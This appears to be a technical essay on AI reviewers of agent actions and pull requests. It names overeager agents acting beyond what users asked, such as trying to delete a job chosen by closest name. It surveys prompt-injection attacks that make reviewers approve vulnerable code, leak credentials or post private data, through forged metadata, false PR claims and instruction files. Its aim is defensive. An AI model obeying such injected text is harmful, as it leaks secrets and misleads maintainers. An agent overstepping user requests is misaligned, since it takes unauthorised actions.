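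Gong and colleagues tested how much the detail of the feedback matters against Sonnet 5. The attacker succeeded in 19 cases (11.9%) when it received only the verdict, 25 (15.7%) when it also received the location of the problem, and 33 when it received the full explanation. Only the difference between the verdict alone and the full explanation was statistically significant, with 14 successes gained and none lost. The reviewer accepted ten of the 33 successful changes on first submission, so feedback can't account for all of them.

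False statements made the code attack succeed more often. When the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer, successes rose to 70 of 159, or 44.0%. In one of these cases, the attacker protected one route to the vulnerability and claimed that an existing check covered the other. The check examined a different value, but the reviewer accepted the explanation without tracing the code. Editing the description alone raised successes only to 41, and replying alone raised them only to 36. Neither increase was statistically significant.

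Gong and colleagues recommend that reviewers explain ordinary problems in full but withhold locations and explanations once a security problem appears. This makes it harder for honest contributors to fix rejected patches. In an earlier experiment that Gong and colleagues cite, coding agents repaired 8% of rejected patches without an explanation and 21% with one. Withholding is also less effective when an attacker can run the same reviewer privately, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did with Claude Code, and read its explanations before submitting anything.

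### Asking the reviewer to be more careful

An operator could leave the claims in place and warn the model about them. Shahriar and colleagues tried this in a simulated review system, testing each model on the C and C++ functions it had correctly flagged without metadata. They added forged metadata that attributed the change to a known maintainer, listed checks it had supposedly passed, and included a remark about the drawbacks of false alarms. A short warning told the model to judge only the code. A detailed one added that the submitter had written all the surrounding text, which might be false. The table gives the share of the flagged functions that each model then called safe.

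| Model | No warning | Short warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |

The detailed warning helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with it. The test had no condition with ordinary, honest metadata, so some of these flips may come from the mere presence of extra text or from variation between runs. This uncertainty matters most for the low flip rates, since those two causes can hardly explain rates near 90%.

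The remark about false alarms was true and made no claim about the code, so a reviewer that verified every factual claim would find nothing wrong with it. On its own, it still flipped more verdicts in every model than the forged author or the list of checks did. The distinction between obeying and believing doesn't fit this case well, because the remark seems to affect how the model weighs one kind of error against another.

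Reviewers in the study by Gong and colleagues did better when their instructions directed them towards the code. The researchers reran the attack against other review strategies in the 33 cases where Sonnet 5 had approved vulnerable code. A reviewer instructed to check whether the change removed the underlying security problem caught 23. One that re-examined the whole change in every round caught 22, and one that had to run a static analysis tool, which looks for known faults without running the program, caught 20. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, caught 18 with the original instructions. Even a reviewer given a working exploit to run missed four.

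The extra checks raised the cost of reviewing these cases from about $12 to between $50 and $96. None of the strategies rejected any of the 33 genuine fixes for the same vulnerabilities, but a sample of 33 could easily miss a false rejection rate of a few percent. The results probably overstate the new strategies' advantage over the default reviewer a little. The researchers chose cases that the default reviewer had approved and didn't run it on them again, though it might have caught some on a second try.

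### Would it help to remove the metadata?

An obvious remedy for misleading descriptions is to delete all descriptions before the review. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on their 32 successful attacks. Removing only the pull request description made the reviewers reject 16 of them. When the researchers also removed the commit messages and code comments, only four still passed, the same four that had passed with a plain description. Partial removal was less reliable with CodeRabbit, where leaving in either the commit message or the comments let one more attack through.

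This is strong evidence that removal stops attacks that rely on metadata. But the researchers tested it only on attacks, so they did not measure its effect on reviews of honest changes. Contributors often use the description to explain why they made a change, how the program should behave afterwards, and what they assumed. If a contributor deletes a safety check because another part of the program now does the same job, the changed lines show only that the check is gone. The reviewer can learn from the description where to look for its replacement.

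In the invented example, before attackers learned to copy the security team's note, changes with the note had a 0.9% chance of being harmful and changes without it had a 10.6% chance. A reviewer that never saw the notes would lose this distinction and have to treat every change as a 5% risk. Removing evidence also deletes lies that would have exposed an attacker, such as the description that claimed a protection that the code removed.

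Peer reviewers of the paper by Shahriar and colleagues objected that it had not tested removing the metadata. The researchers replied that the trade-off depends on the kind of metadata. Author names and branch names are easy to do without, but attacks through them were generally the weakest. Descriptions and commit messages carried the strongest attacks and also hold the most useful context. The researchers suggest hiding the descriptions and commit messages while the model judges security, then showing them when it judges whether the code does what its author intended. This seems a sensible compromise, because the second step treats the description as claims to check against the code. None of these three studies tested it, and a model that hasn't seen the description may reject honest changes more often in the first step.

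Removal would not stop an attacker who hides the problem in the code. Gong and colleagues' basic attack used a neutral description and allowed no replies, and it still succeeded in about a fifth of cases against Sonnet 5. Removal is also hard to apply to what a reviewer finds with its tools. The README in `old-data` is one of the files the main agent wants to delete, and it may be the only record of what the others are for. Without it, the reviewer would have to base its verdict on little more than file names and dates.

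## What harm is possible if the reviewer can only read?

Suppose the reviewer relies on the README in `old-data` and approves the deletion. Its read-only tools work as intended and change no files, but the main agent then deletes the directory.

A reviewer with read-only tools can't use them to change anything, but if it is misled, it can still do damage if it sees secret information or if someone acts on what it writes.

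Many reviewers can see secrets. An account with no write access to any repository may still be able to read all of a company's private ones. Secrets also turn up where operators don't expect them. GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs, including many AI reviews, on a temporary machine called a runner. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard step for copying a project onto the runner also saves the job's access token in a configuration file beside the code. A reviewer's tool that can open any file on the runner can therefore read the token.

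Microsoft (2026) found a similar gap in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's agent on a runner. Anthropic had confined the agent's shell commands to a sandbox with the secrets removed, but the file-reading tool ran outside it. Microsoft's testers used injected text to make the agent read an Anthropic API key with that tool. Anthropic fixed the problem on 5 May 2026, six days after the report, by blocking the tool from reading the sensitive files.

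### Where the reviewer's output goes

When an approval reviewer approves the main agent's command, the command runs. Similarly, a code reviewer's approval gets a change merged if the project merges approved changes automatically. If a maintainer makes the final decision, the approval may affect only how closely the maintainer reads the change, but that is still useful to an attacker.

Microsoft observed an attempted attack in a copy of a documentation project where a bot could search the project, read its files and open pull requests. Someone filed an issue that posed as a feature request, and the bot responded with a pull request that added a hidden script to a documentation page. If the pull request had been merged, the script would have stolen session tokens from the site's visitors. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test what worked. A reviewer with no power to edit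 the page could still have let the script through by approving the pull request.

The reviewer's reasons for a refusal can also cause harm, because the main agent may read them to decide what to try next. If the reviewer writes that the project recommends clearing `old-data` with a particular script, it repeats a suggestion from the README. The main agent may trust that suggestion when it comes from the reviewer, even if it would have distrusted it in the README. This route has less direct evidence than the others, although in NVIDIA's test a comment written by one agent misled the model that summarised the change.

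A reviewer that posts its findings in public can disclose what it has read. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes Noma Security's test of GitHub's Agentic Workflows. The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and comment on issues. Noma opened an issue, posing as a sales executive, that asked, among other things, what the README in a private repository said. The agent posted the README's contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Noma got past them with a small change of wording. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma proposed adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it.

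Fetching a web page can disclose data too. The requested address can include private text, which whoever runs the server receives even if the server sends nothing back. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) reports a leak of this kind from GitHub's Copilot Chat. When a developer asked about a pull request, hidden text in it made Copilot search the developer's private repositories, and the data left through the service GitHub uses to load external images. GitHub fixed the leak by turning off images in Copilot Chat, according to VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*.

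Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. A reviewer that investigates other people's work in a private codebase has the first two as part of its job, so whether it can leak anything depends on where its output and requests can go.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a much older example of the same problem, involving a compiler on a shared computer at a company called Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right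 to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy traces the confusion to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission on its directory, with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. He recommends capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without access to the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

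In `old-data`, the README's author may have no power to approve a deletion, but the reviewer does. If the note persuades the reviewer, the author has used the reviewer's power. Capabilities are harder to apply to the reviewer than to the compiler. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so a better system could have asked for a capability at that point. The reviewer's verdict depends on its whole context, and an "approve" doesn't show whether the user's wishes or the README produced it.

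David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports, and advises developers to reduce the impact of an attack as well as its likelihood. In his article for the NCSC, he measures impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. For an approval reviewer, the worst case would also include the attacker choosing the verdict. Assuming the worst case is sensible when deciding which powers to grant, but it overstates how often attacks would succeed, since models resist many of them.

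### The GitHub Actions disclosure of April 2026

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University disclosed attacks on three AI agents that run in GitHub Actions, the credential thefts that Nakibly and Babo cite. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that text in a pull request title made one of them, Anthropic's reviewer Claude Code Security Review, run shell commands and publish credentials as though they were a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action leaked an API key after an attack through an issue's title and comments, and GitHub's Copilot agent leaked four credentials after reading a hidden comment in an issue.

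All three agents could run commands on a machine that also held secrets, and each had a way to publish the result. The first two start automatically, but Copilot starts only when somebody assigns it the issue. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from a fork (a contributor's own copy of the project). A stranger's pull request is therefore most dangerous where the project has chosen settings that give it secrets.

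Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. It blocked one command the attack had used, and Google added warnings to its agent's instructions. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. In March, it had published plans to scope secrets more narrowly and add a firewall for outgoing traffic. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic's and Google's changes leave the agents' tools much as they were, although he did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

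In these thefts, the attackers obtained the credentials with shell commands, which a read-only reviewer cannot run. But a few weeks later, Microsoft obtained a key from Claude Code's more general GitHub Action using only the file reader, so removing the shell would not have been a complete remedy.

### The Azure DevOps flaw of July 2026

Microsoft supplies a server that lets AI agents work with Azure DevOps, its service for hosting and building code, using the permissions of the person who runs the agent. In July 2026, as The Hacker News reported, the company Manifold Security showed that a hidden comment in a pull request description could take control of an agent reviewing the change. The agent started an automated job in another project, read a confidential wiki page there, and posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where an attacker without access to the wiki page could read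 it.

Manifold reproduced this with Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In each case, the attack required the reviewer's account to have wider access than the attacker's and the agent to be able to use its tools without asking for permission. Manifold calls the difference in access normal, since reviewers are often more senior than contributors. Microsoft had put delimiters around untrusted text from wiki pages and build logs, but not around pull request descriptions.

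Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and noted that the attacker needs write access to a project and that a second person has to run an AI tool on the text. It advised customers to review changes before asking an AI tool to act on them, which doesn't help much if the page hides the comment. By 21 July, Microsoft had not released a fix, and no one had publicly reported use of the technique outside Manifold's tests.

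Starting the job and posting the comment both required more than read access, and without a comment or some other outlet the attacker would never have seen the page. A reviewer has no obvious need to start jobs, but many reviewers normally report by posting comments. For these, it may be more useful to restrict what they can read, since a reviewer of one project seldom needs another project's confidential wiki.

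### What GitInject tested

Most earlier tests of prompt injection imitate an agent's tools, returning a made-up result when the model asks to run a command. *GitInject*, the framework built by Isbarov and colleagues, instead creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow and submits the attack as an outsider could. GitHub runs the job as usual, and the framework then checks what happened, for instance whether a token appeared in a comment, before deleting the repository. These checks can't detect that a review missed a flaw, so a language model graded the output of attacks meant to cause that, and the researchers checked every grade they reported.

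The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each one five times with each model. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 worked with at least one model, and every company's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

One attack used no shell command or stolen credential and required only that the reviewer read a pull request. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret tokens. It also added an instruction file with a directive not to flag such comparisons because a separate security team checked them. Claude's reviewer reported other problems but described the token comparisons as appropriate. Without the instruction file, it reported the flaw. The attack relied on a false statement about who was responsible, much like the note in `old-data`.

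Attacks placed in instruction files were far more effective than those in other text. Seven of nine models complied with both instruction-file attacks. Six resisted every attack in a pull request or issue description, except for one attack that only ran up costs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with both. The researchers don't infer a trend because they tested only two such attacks per model. The two attacks they repeated on GitLab and Hugging Face succeeded there in all five runs.

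The researchers also measured how much several workflow changes helped, using the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five ordinary review tasks.

| Change to the workflow | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Stop saving the access token beside the code | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict shell commands | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 | 3 |
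| All three changes above | 4 | 2 |
| Remove the agent's power to merge | 4 | 9 |
| Review only changes by trusted authors | 4 | 0 |

Restricting the shell stopped all the credential thefts. Of the five attacks that remained, four manipulated the review and one sent the agent a very long description to run up the project owner's model charges. That attack cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request, or $0.32 if the model refused. The owner would pay these small sums even if the reviewer had no tools.

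The result for the power to merge is less discouraging than it looks, because an attack on the reviewer's judgement counted as a success if the review missed the flaw, whether or not anyone merged the change. Without that power, the agent could not merge the flawed change itself, so a maintainer still had a chance to find the flaw. But the maintainer would start from a review that wrongly suggested the code was sound.

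Live testing gave very different results from simulation. Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 attack cases on GitHub and compared the results with the predictions of three simulators. Fourteen attacks worked. One simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of them and wrongly predicted success for eight that failed. The other two, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all fourteen. Simulated runners do not contain the token that the copying step saves, so a model that follows the instruction to look for it finds nothing. In a separate case, an attack worked every time from the repository owner's account but never started from an outsider's, because the workflow checks a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case.

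An attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. The researchers changed the trigger of Google's workflow to give pull requests from forks access to secrets, an option that Google documents with a security warning. They reported the flaws to the companies before publication, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

### Which power makes which harm possible

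Most of these harms need more than one power, or someone else who acts on the result.

| Power | Harm it makes possible | What else the harm needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public files | Hostile text distorts the verdict or the reasons | A person or program that relies on the review | The missed token flaw in *GitInject* |
| Read secrets | Private data enters the reviewer's context | A way out, such as a comment, a log or a web request | The API key in Microsoft's test |
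| Post comments | The reviewer publishes private data or passes on false claims | Access to the data, or readers who trust the comment | The Azure DevOps wiki page |
| Reach the network | A request carries private data to an outside server | Access to the data | The Copilot Chat leak |
| Approve actions | A harmful command runs, or a harmful change enters the project | Another agent or a contributor that proposes it | The deletion of `old-data` |

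## Should an approval reviewer see tool outputs at all?

The README in `old-data` can mislead an approval reviewer only if the reviewer sees its text. Anthropic's Claude Code mostly keeps such text out of the review, while OpenAI's Codex includes it.

### What each reviewer receives

When Codex's main agent asks to act outside its sandbox, the reviewer receives the exact action and a shortened record of the conversation. According to OpenAI, this record typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's updates to the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It leaves out the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

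The first version of the software, in *Add guardian approval MVP*, built this record from every user message and up to 40 of the most recent other entries. It kept all the user messages because they carry the user's intent and authorisation. Tool calls and outputs had a budget of 10,000 tokens, separate from an equal budget for messages, so a long log could not displace the user's messages. The software cut each tool entry to about 1,000 tokens, so ten long entries could use up the tool budget. According to a comment in the code, the reviewer often needs both the agent's exact query and the evidence it returned to decide whether an action is justified.

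Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the opposite choice. File reads and ordinary edits inside the project run without review, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier for review. Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the main agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose, its descriptions of the calls or anything the tools returned. Anthropic's current documentation adds that the classifier also receives the project's CLAUDE.md, but not read-only calls such as file searches. This describes only the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, a server now reviews the actions instead.

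| Input | Codex reviewer | Claude Code classifier |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Main agent's visible messages | Yes | No |
| Main agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Relevant ones | All except read-only lookups |
| Tool outputs | Relevant ones, shortened | No |
| Other facts about the environment | Occasional read-only checks | Selected facts, such as whether there is uncommitted work |

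### What a reviewer can learn from the outputs

Suppose a user tells an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searches a computing cluster and proposes to cancel job `abc123`. If the search results list the job's owner, a reviewer that sees them can approve the cancellation when the owner is the user and refuse it when the owner is a colleague. Anthropic's log of internal incidents has a similar case, in which an agent searched a cluster, chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.

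A reviewer that doesn't see tool outputs gets the same input whether the job to be cancelled belongs to the user or a colleague. If it approves with probability $p$, it wrongly approves cancelling the colleague's job with probability $p$ and wrongly refuses to cancel the user's own with probability $1-p$. These error rates add up to 1 however capable the model is, though a cautious policy can make nearly all the errors refusals.

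Anthropic accepts this drawback. If the user never named the job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the identifier in a query or made it up. Anthropic therefore instructs it to treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user can then name the job, so a wrong refusal often means one extra question.

Tool outputs can also show where an action's target came from. If a user asks an agent to send a report to a supplier, the agent has to find the supplier's upload address. An address from the company's own settings deserves more trust than one from a public issue, but the upload command looks the same in both cases. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI intends its reviewer to block actions that follow instructions from untrusted content against the user's wishes. A reviewer can recognise such actions more directly if it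 receives that content.

Scripts pose a similar problem. If the main agent writes a script and then runs it, Claude Code's classifier can judge the script because the call that wrote it contains the text. If the script was in the project before the session began, the command may contain only its name. In that case, Codex's reviewer could read the script in an earlier tool output or open the file.

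A fault in Codex shows what happens when a reviewer loses this context. In the first version, if the user's messages alone exceeded their budget, the software replaced the whole transcript with a one-line placeholder. Lin (2026), in *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget*, describes a request for network access where the reviewer saw the host name and a note that the sandbox had blocked the connection, but not why the agent wanted to connect. After Lin's fix, the reviewer of the same request also saw the upload command, its result, and the user's instruction to investigate and retry failed uploads.

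This example is a strong reason to show the reviewer some of the conversation, but a weaker reason to show it tool outputs. The command's result showed only that the sandbox had blocked network access, which the reviewer had already read in the note. All the new information came from the user's messages and the tool call, and Claude Code's classifier would have received both.

### What removing them guarantees

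If the classifier doesn't see tool outputs, they can affect its verdict only through the actions the main agent proposes. As long as the user messages and tool calls stay the same, changing the text of a README cannot change the verdict, apart from the model's ordinary variation between runs. This holds even for a model that would accept any claim or follow any instruction in the README.

Codex doesn't have this guarantee. Its first version told the reviewer to treat the transcript, tool results and proposed action as untrusted evidence, not as instructions. The reviewer has to apply this advice correctly each time, and even then it can accept a false claim of approval.

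Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs tool outputs. In its example, a file tells the agent to send the project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords and keys, to an outside address for "validation", and the agent proposes the upload. The classifier doesn't receive that instruction, but it can refuse the upload because the user never asked to send secrets to that address. The verdict is the same whether the agent was following an attacker or making its own mistake.

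In `old-data`, Claude Code's default rules would block the irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session. If the user had named the directory and asked for its deletion, the classifier could treat that as consent. Either way, the classifier would not see the note about the data team's approval. If the team had approved, the user would have to say so. This is inconvenient, but the user is a better source than an unsigned file.

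The argument is weaker when the user's request is broad. Sending secrets to a stranger conflicts with almost any request, but an attacker might prefer an action that seems to belong to the task. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" may not have agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that risky actions may pass when the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier lacks context about the environment. Removing tool outputs doesn't clarify the user's intent, and it can leave the classifier with even less context.

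Anthropic removes the main agent's prose for a different reason. An agent trying to finish its task might claim that the user had implicitly approved an action, and the classifier might accept the claim. OpenAI shows its reviewer the agent's visible messages. But the main agent is trained to finish the task, which seems a good reason to distrust its account of its own request even when no attacker is involved.

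### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Anthropic also tried adding the main agent's messages and the tool results, but the classifier then did worse on a set of real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the decision. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for because it could no longer read their requests. Anthropic therefore chose user messages plus tool calls.

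The result with tool calls alone is easy to accept, since a reviewer cannot judge consent without the user's words. The result with more inputs is harder to interpret because Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results together, and either could have caused the decline. Half of Anthropic's explanation, about framing, applies mainly to the messages. A classifier that received tool results without the agent's messages might have done better or worse than the one Anthropic chose.

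The overeager set contains only 52 actions, so one changed verdict shifts the miss rate by almost two percentage points. Anthropic doesn't report how large the decline was. The classifier should have blocked every action in the set, so the set can't show whether tool results would have prevented wrong refusals, such as refusing to cancel the user's own job. It also doesn't measure prompt injection, which is Anthropic's main reason for removing the results. The comparison is some evidence that extra context can distract a reviewer, but it doesn't show that the distraction outweighs what the outputs add.

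### Adding facts instead of outputs

Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier more information about the environment without giving it the raw outputs. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and reports to the classifier whether there are staged, modified or untracked files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the system also checks whether a code upload would go to a public, private or trusted repository. The command may not show whether an upload is routine or a leak, because that can depend on the repository.

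Some of this followed tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including repository visibility and the state of git. The classifier missed fewer attacks in a retest, which suggests it had lacked facts it needed. But Anthropic added rules for handling data at the same time, so the retest does not establish how much the extra context helped.

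Another rule requires the classifier to block a command that would delete everything in a directory if the command names the directory only through a variable whose value the classifier hasn't received. The main agent can try again with the actual path in the command. The classifier then has the directory's path, but still has no information about its contents.

Operators can give the classifier further facts through a hook, a script that runs automatically after a tool call. The hook can attach a note, which the classifier reads as context from the application. The operator has to choose the note's contents carefully, because copying raw output into it would let hostile text back in and present it as coming from a more trusted source.

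OpenAI has also updated its reviewer, Auto-review. Anthropic noted in August 2026 that a new version had come out the week before, and *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) reports that a Codex update on 5 August brought safer review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI's current documentation lists tool outputs among the reviewer's inputs, so the main difference between the two designs remains.

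### Hostile text inside a tool call

Removing tool outputs doesn't remove all outside text, because the main agent can copy some of it into a tool call. In the NVIDIA test, Codex added an attacker's comment to a source file. If an agent added such a comment to a script and then asked to run it, the comment would reach even a classifier that received only user messages and tool calls.

Anthropic can hide the agent's description of a command from the classifier, but not the command itself. The classifier is meant to judge what an action does, so it has to read the scripts the agent writes. It also has to read commit messages and pull request descriptions that are about to become public, because the agent might have put private details in them. All of these can contain persuasive text, but removing them would prevent the checks.

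In Codex, the main agent can argue for approval by including a justification with the action it proposes. Cunningham's early change in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* kept this justification in the action's structured data and stopped the software from repeating it as separate context. This makes the argument less prominent, but the reviewer still receives it.

Hostile text can also reach Claude Code's classifier when the main agent delegates work to a second agent, called a subagent. When the classifier reviews the subagent's work, it receives the main agent's instructions in place of the user's messages, so a task that came from a hostile file could look like the user's request. Anthropic therefore has the classifier compare the task with the user's real messages before the subagent starts, while those messages are still available. After the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews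 its work and its final report, which the subagent writes and which may repeat what it read. If the classifier flags a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

Users can also bring in outside text. A user who pastes an error log into the conversation puts text they didn't write among the messages that the classifier relies on to determine consent.

These routes give an attacker less access to the classifier than showing it every output would. To reach it through a tool call, an attacker must first get the main agent to copy the part of the text that serves the attack into an action. Anthropic also scans tool outputs before the main agent reads them, which may stop some attacks. But any text that reaches the classifier can still mislead it.

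### Reviewers that judge code or documents

An LLM code reviewer cannot avoid prompt injection by refusing outside text, because the code it reviews comes from outside. It could ignore the pull request description, and the experiments on metadata suggest that this would stop some attacks. But it has to read the changed lines, including any names and strings the contributor chose, and it usually needs the surrounding code too, as OpenAI's tests showed. A model that grades CVs or research papers can leave out even less of its input.

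Anthropic's design works because an approval reviewer can often judge an action by comparing it with the user's request. When a stranger submits a pull request, the reviewer has no user's request to compare it with. The maintainers may have published rules for contributions, but the reviewer has to read the code to tell whether the change follows them.

### What would settle the choice

For approval reviewers, the disagreement comes down to how often the right verdict depends on a fact found only in tool outputs, and how much the outputs increase the risk of a successful attack. Let $q$ be the share of requests that depend on such a fact, and $g$ the reduction in the chance of an error on those requests when the reviewer receives the outputs. Let $a$ be the share of requests whose outputs contain text aimed at the reviewer, and $h$ the increase in the chance of an error that this text causes.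 Finally, let $d$ be the share of all requests on which the outputs cause a new error without any attack, for instance by distracting the reviewer. If $L_q$, $L_a$ and $L_d$ are the average costs of the three kinds of error, showing the outputs is worthwhile when

$$q\,g\,L_q > a\,h\,L_a + d\,L_d$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $q$ is 2% and $g$ is 0.5, so the outputs prevent an error in one request out of 100. Suppose also that $a$ is one in 10,000, $h$ is 0.3 and $d$ is zero. The outputs then prevent about 333 errors for every one they cause. They would still do more harm than good if the average successful attack did more than 333 times as much harm as the average error they prevented. This is possible because a needless refusal may only waste a minute, while a stolen password may do much more harm.

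The count of hidden attacks on GitHub is too narrow to estimate $a$, and $a$ could also rise once attackers learned that a widely used reviewer reads tool outputs. To estimate $q$, researchers could ask people to judge a sample of real requests using only the user's messages and the tool calls, then show them the outputs and record how often the correct verdict changed.

A controlled comparison would keep the model, policy and answer format the same and vary only the inputs. It would replay recorded sessions up to each request, so that every version of the reviewer judged the same action. One version would receive user messages and tool calls. Others would add the tool outputs, the main agent's prose, or both, which would separate the effects of the two changes Anthropic made together. A fifth would receive selected facts from the software in place of the outputs.

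The sessions would need to include ordinary requests as well as pairs like the two cluster jobs, where the action is the same but the outputs make one safe and the other harmful. For the attack cases, the researchers would add text aimed at the reviewer to the outputs and leave the proposed action unchanged, so they could attribute any consistent change in the verdict to that text. They would count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately and repeat each review to allow for variation between runs.

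A replay with fixed actions would favour the versions without outputs, because attacks could not reach the reviewer through the main agent's tool calls. A second round would therefore have to run the main agent live, with attackers who know what the reviewer receives and can adapt to it. Anthropic commissioned a comparison of Claude Code and Codex that ran complete agents, and fewer attacks succeeded against Claude Code. But the two products use different models for both the main agent and the reviewer, and the attacks were not tailored to either reviewer's inputs, so the result cannot show whether removing the outputs was the reason.

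## How should a reviewer treat what its tools return?

Even if an operator keeps the main agent's tool outputs out of the review, a reviewer with read-only tools will still read text written by outsiders when it does its own lookups. It needs to use that text without letting whoever wrote it decide the case. Some steps of the procedure below come from the written rules of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reviewers, and others follow from the attacks described above.

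1. Fix the question, and whose permission counts, before reading any evidence.
2. Record who could have written each item.
3. Separate what the tool observed from what the text claims.
4. Give embedded instructions no authority.
5. Check decisive claims against a source that the interested party cannot edit.
6. Treat missing or truncated evidence as unknown.
7. Decide under the original policy, and cite the evidence used.

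### Before the first lookup

Suppose the user asked the main agent only to free some disk space, and the agent proposed deleting `old-data`. The reviewer must decide whether that exact command may run now. If its policy allows an irreversible deletion only with the user's consent, it has to find out whether this deletion is irreversible and whether the user agreed to it. A reviewer that opened the README before identifying these two questions might ask only whether the data team approved, because that is the information in the README.

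The reviewer also has to know whose permission counts. The operator sets the policy, and the user can give permission within its limits. The data team could also give permission, but only if the policy names the team and specifies how it records its approvals. Text in the project's files cannot give anyone this authority, because people who can edit those files could then authorise themselves.

OpenAI built some of this separation into Codex. In *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the reviewer did not inherit the user's or the project's rules about which commands may run, since those rules could shape the review or silently approve commands. In *Use workspace requirements for guardian prompt override (#14727)*, OpenAI later let a company's administrators replace the review policy but deliberately prevented ordinary user, project and session settings from overriding it. Individual users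 can now set a policy too, but the administrators' policy takes precedence.

The separation may have been incomplete. One of the automated tests for the early reviewer removed an AGENTS.md entry that could otherwise appear in a user message ahead of the policy. This suggests that a project's instruction file could reach the reviewer with more authority than a tool result.

### What the tool observed

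Provenance means where a piece of content came from and who could have written or altered it. The reviewer should record the README's provenance as "anyone who can write to this directory", even if the data team's name is at the top of the file. That group includes the main agent, which may have edited the README earlier in the session.

Software can sometimes establish where text came from more reliably than the model can. When the sandbox blocks a connection, the sandbox writes the error report, while the main agent writes the argument for retrying the same request. Cunningham (2026), in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, had Codex send the reviewer the sandbox's own reason for a retry.

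A tool can accurately return a file whose contents are false. A reviewer who reads a mention of an approval in the README has confirmed only that the mention is there. Similarly, `git log` shows whatever author name somebody entered, and a test log may contain "all tests passed" because a program printed those words without running any tests.

The directory listing is closer to direct observation, because the file system supplies the file sizes. But people choose the file names, and anyone who can write to a file can usually change its modification date.

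The README's remark that no further check is needed is also only its author's claim, and it gives the reviewer no reason to stop checking. A pointer to another file may be more useful. The reviewer can follow it if that file would help answer the original question, but should still make the lookups it had already planned.

### Claims that would decide the case

A reviewer can't check every statement it reads, so it should check the ones that would change its verdict if they were false. A false claim of approval in the README matters, for example, but a mistake about the year the files were created probably doesn't.

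The check needs a source that no interested party can edit. Interested parties here include the README's author and the main agent, which has a task to finish. A second document by the same author, such as the retention rules in `docs/retention.md`, adds almost no evidence. Better sources would be the user or a system where only the data team can record decisions. The reviewer can check a claim about what code does by tracing the code, or by running it if its tools allow.

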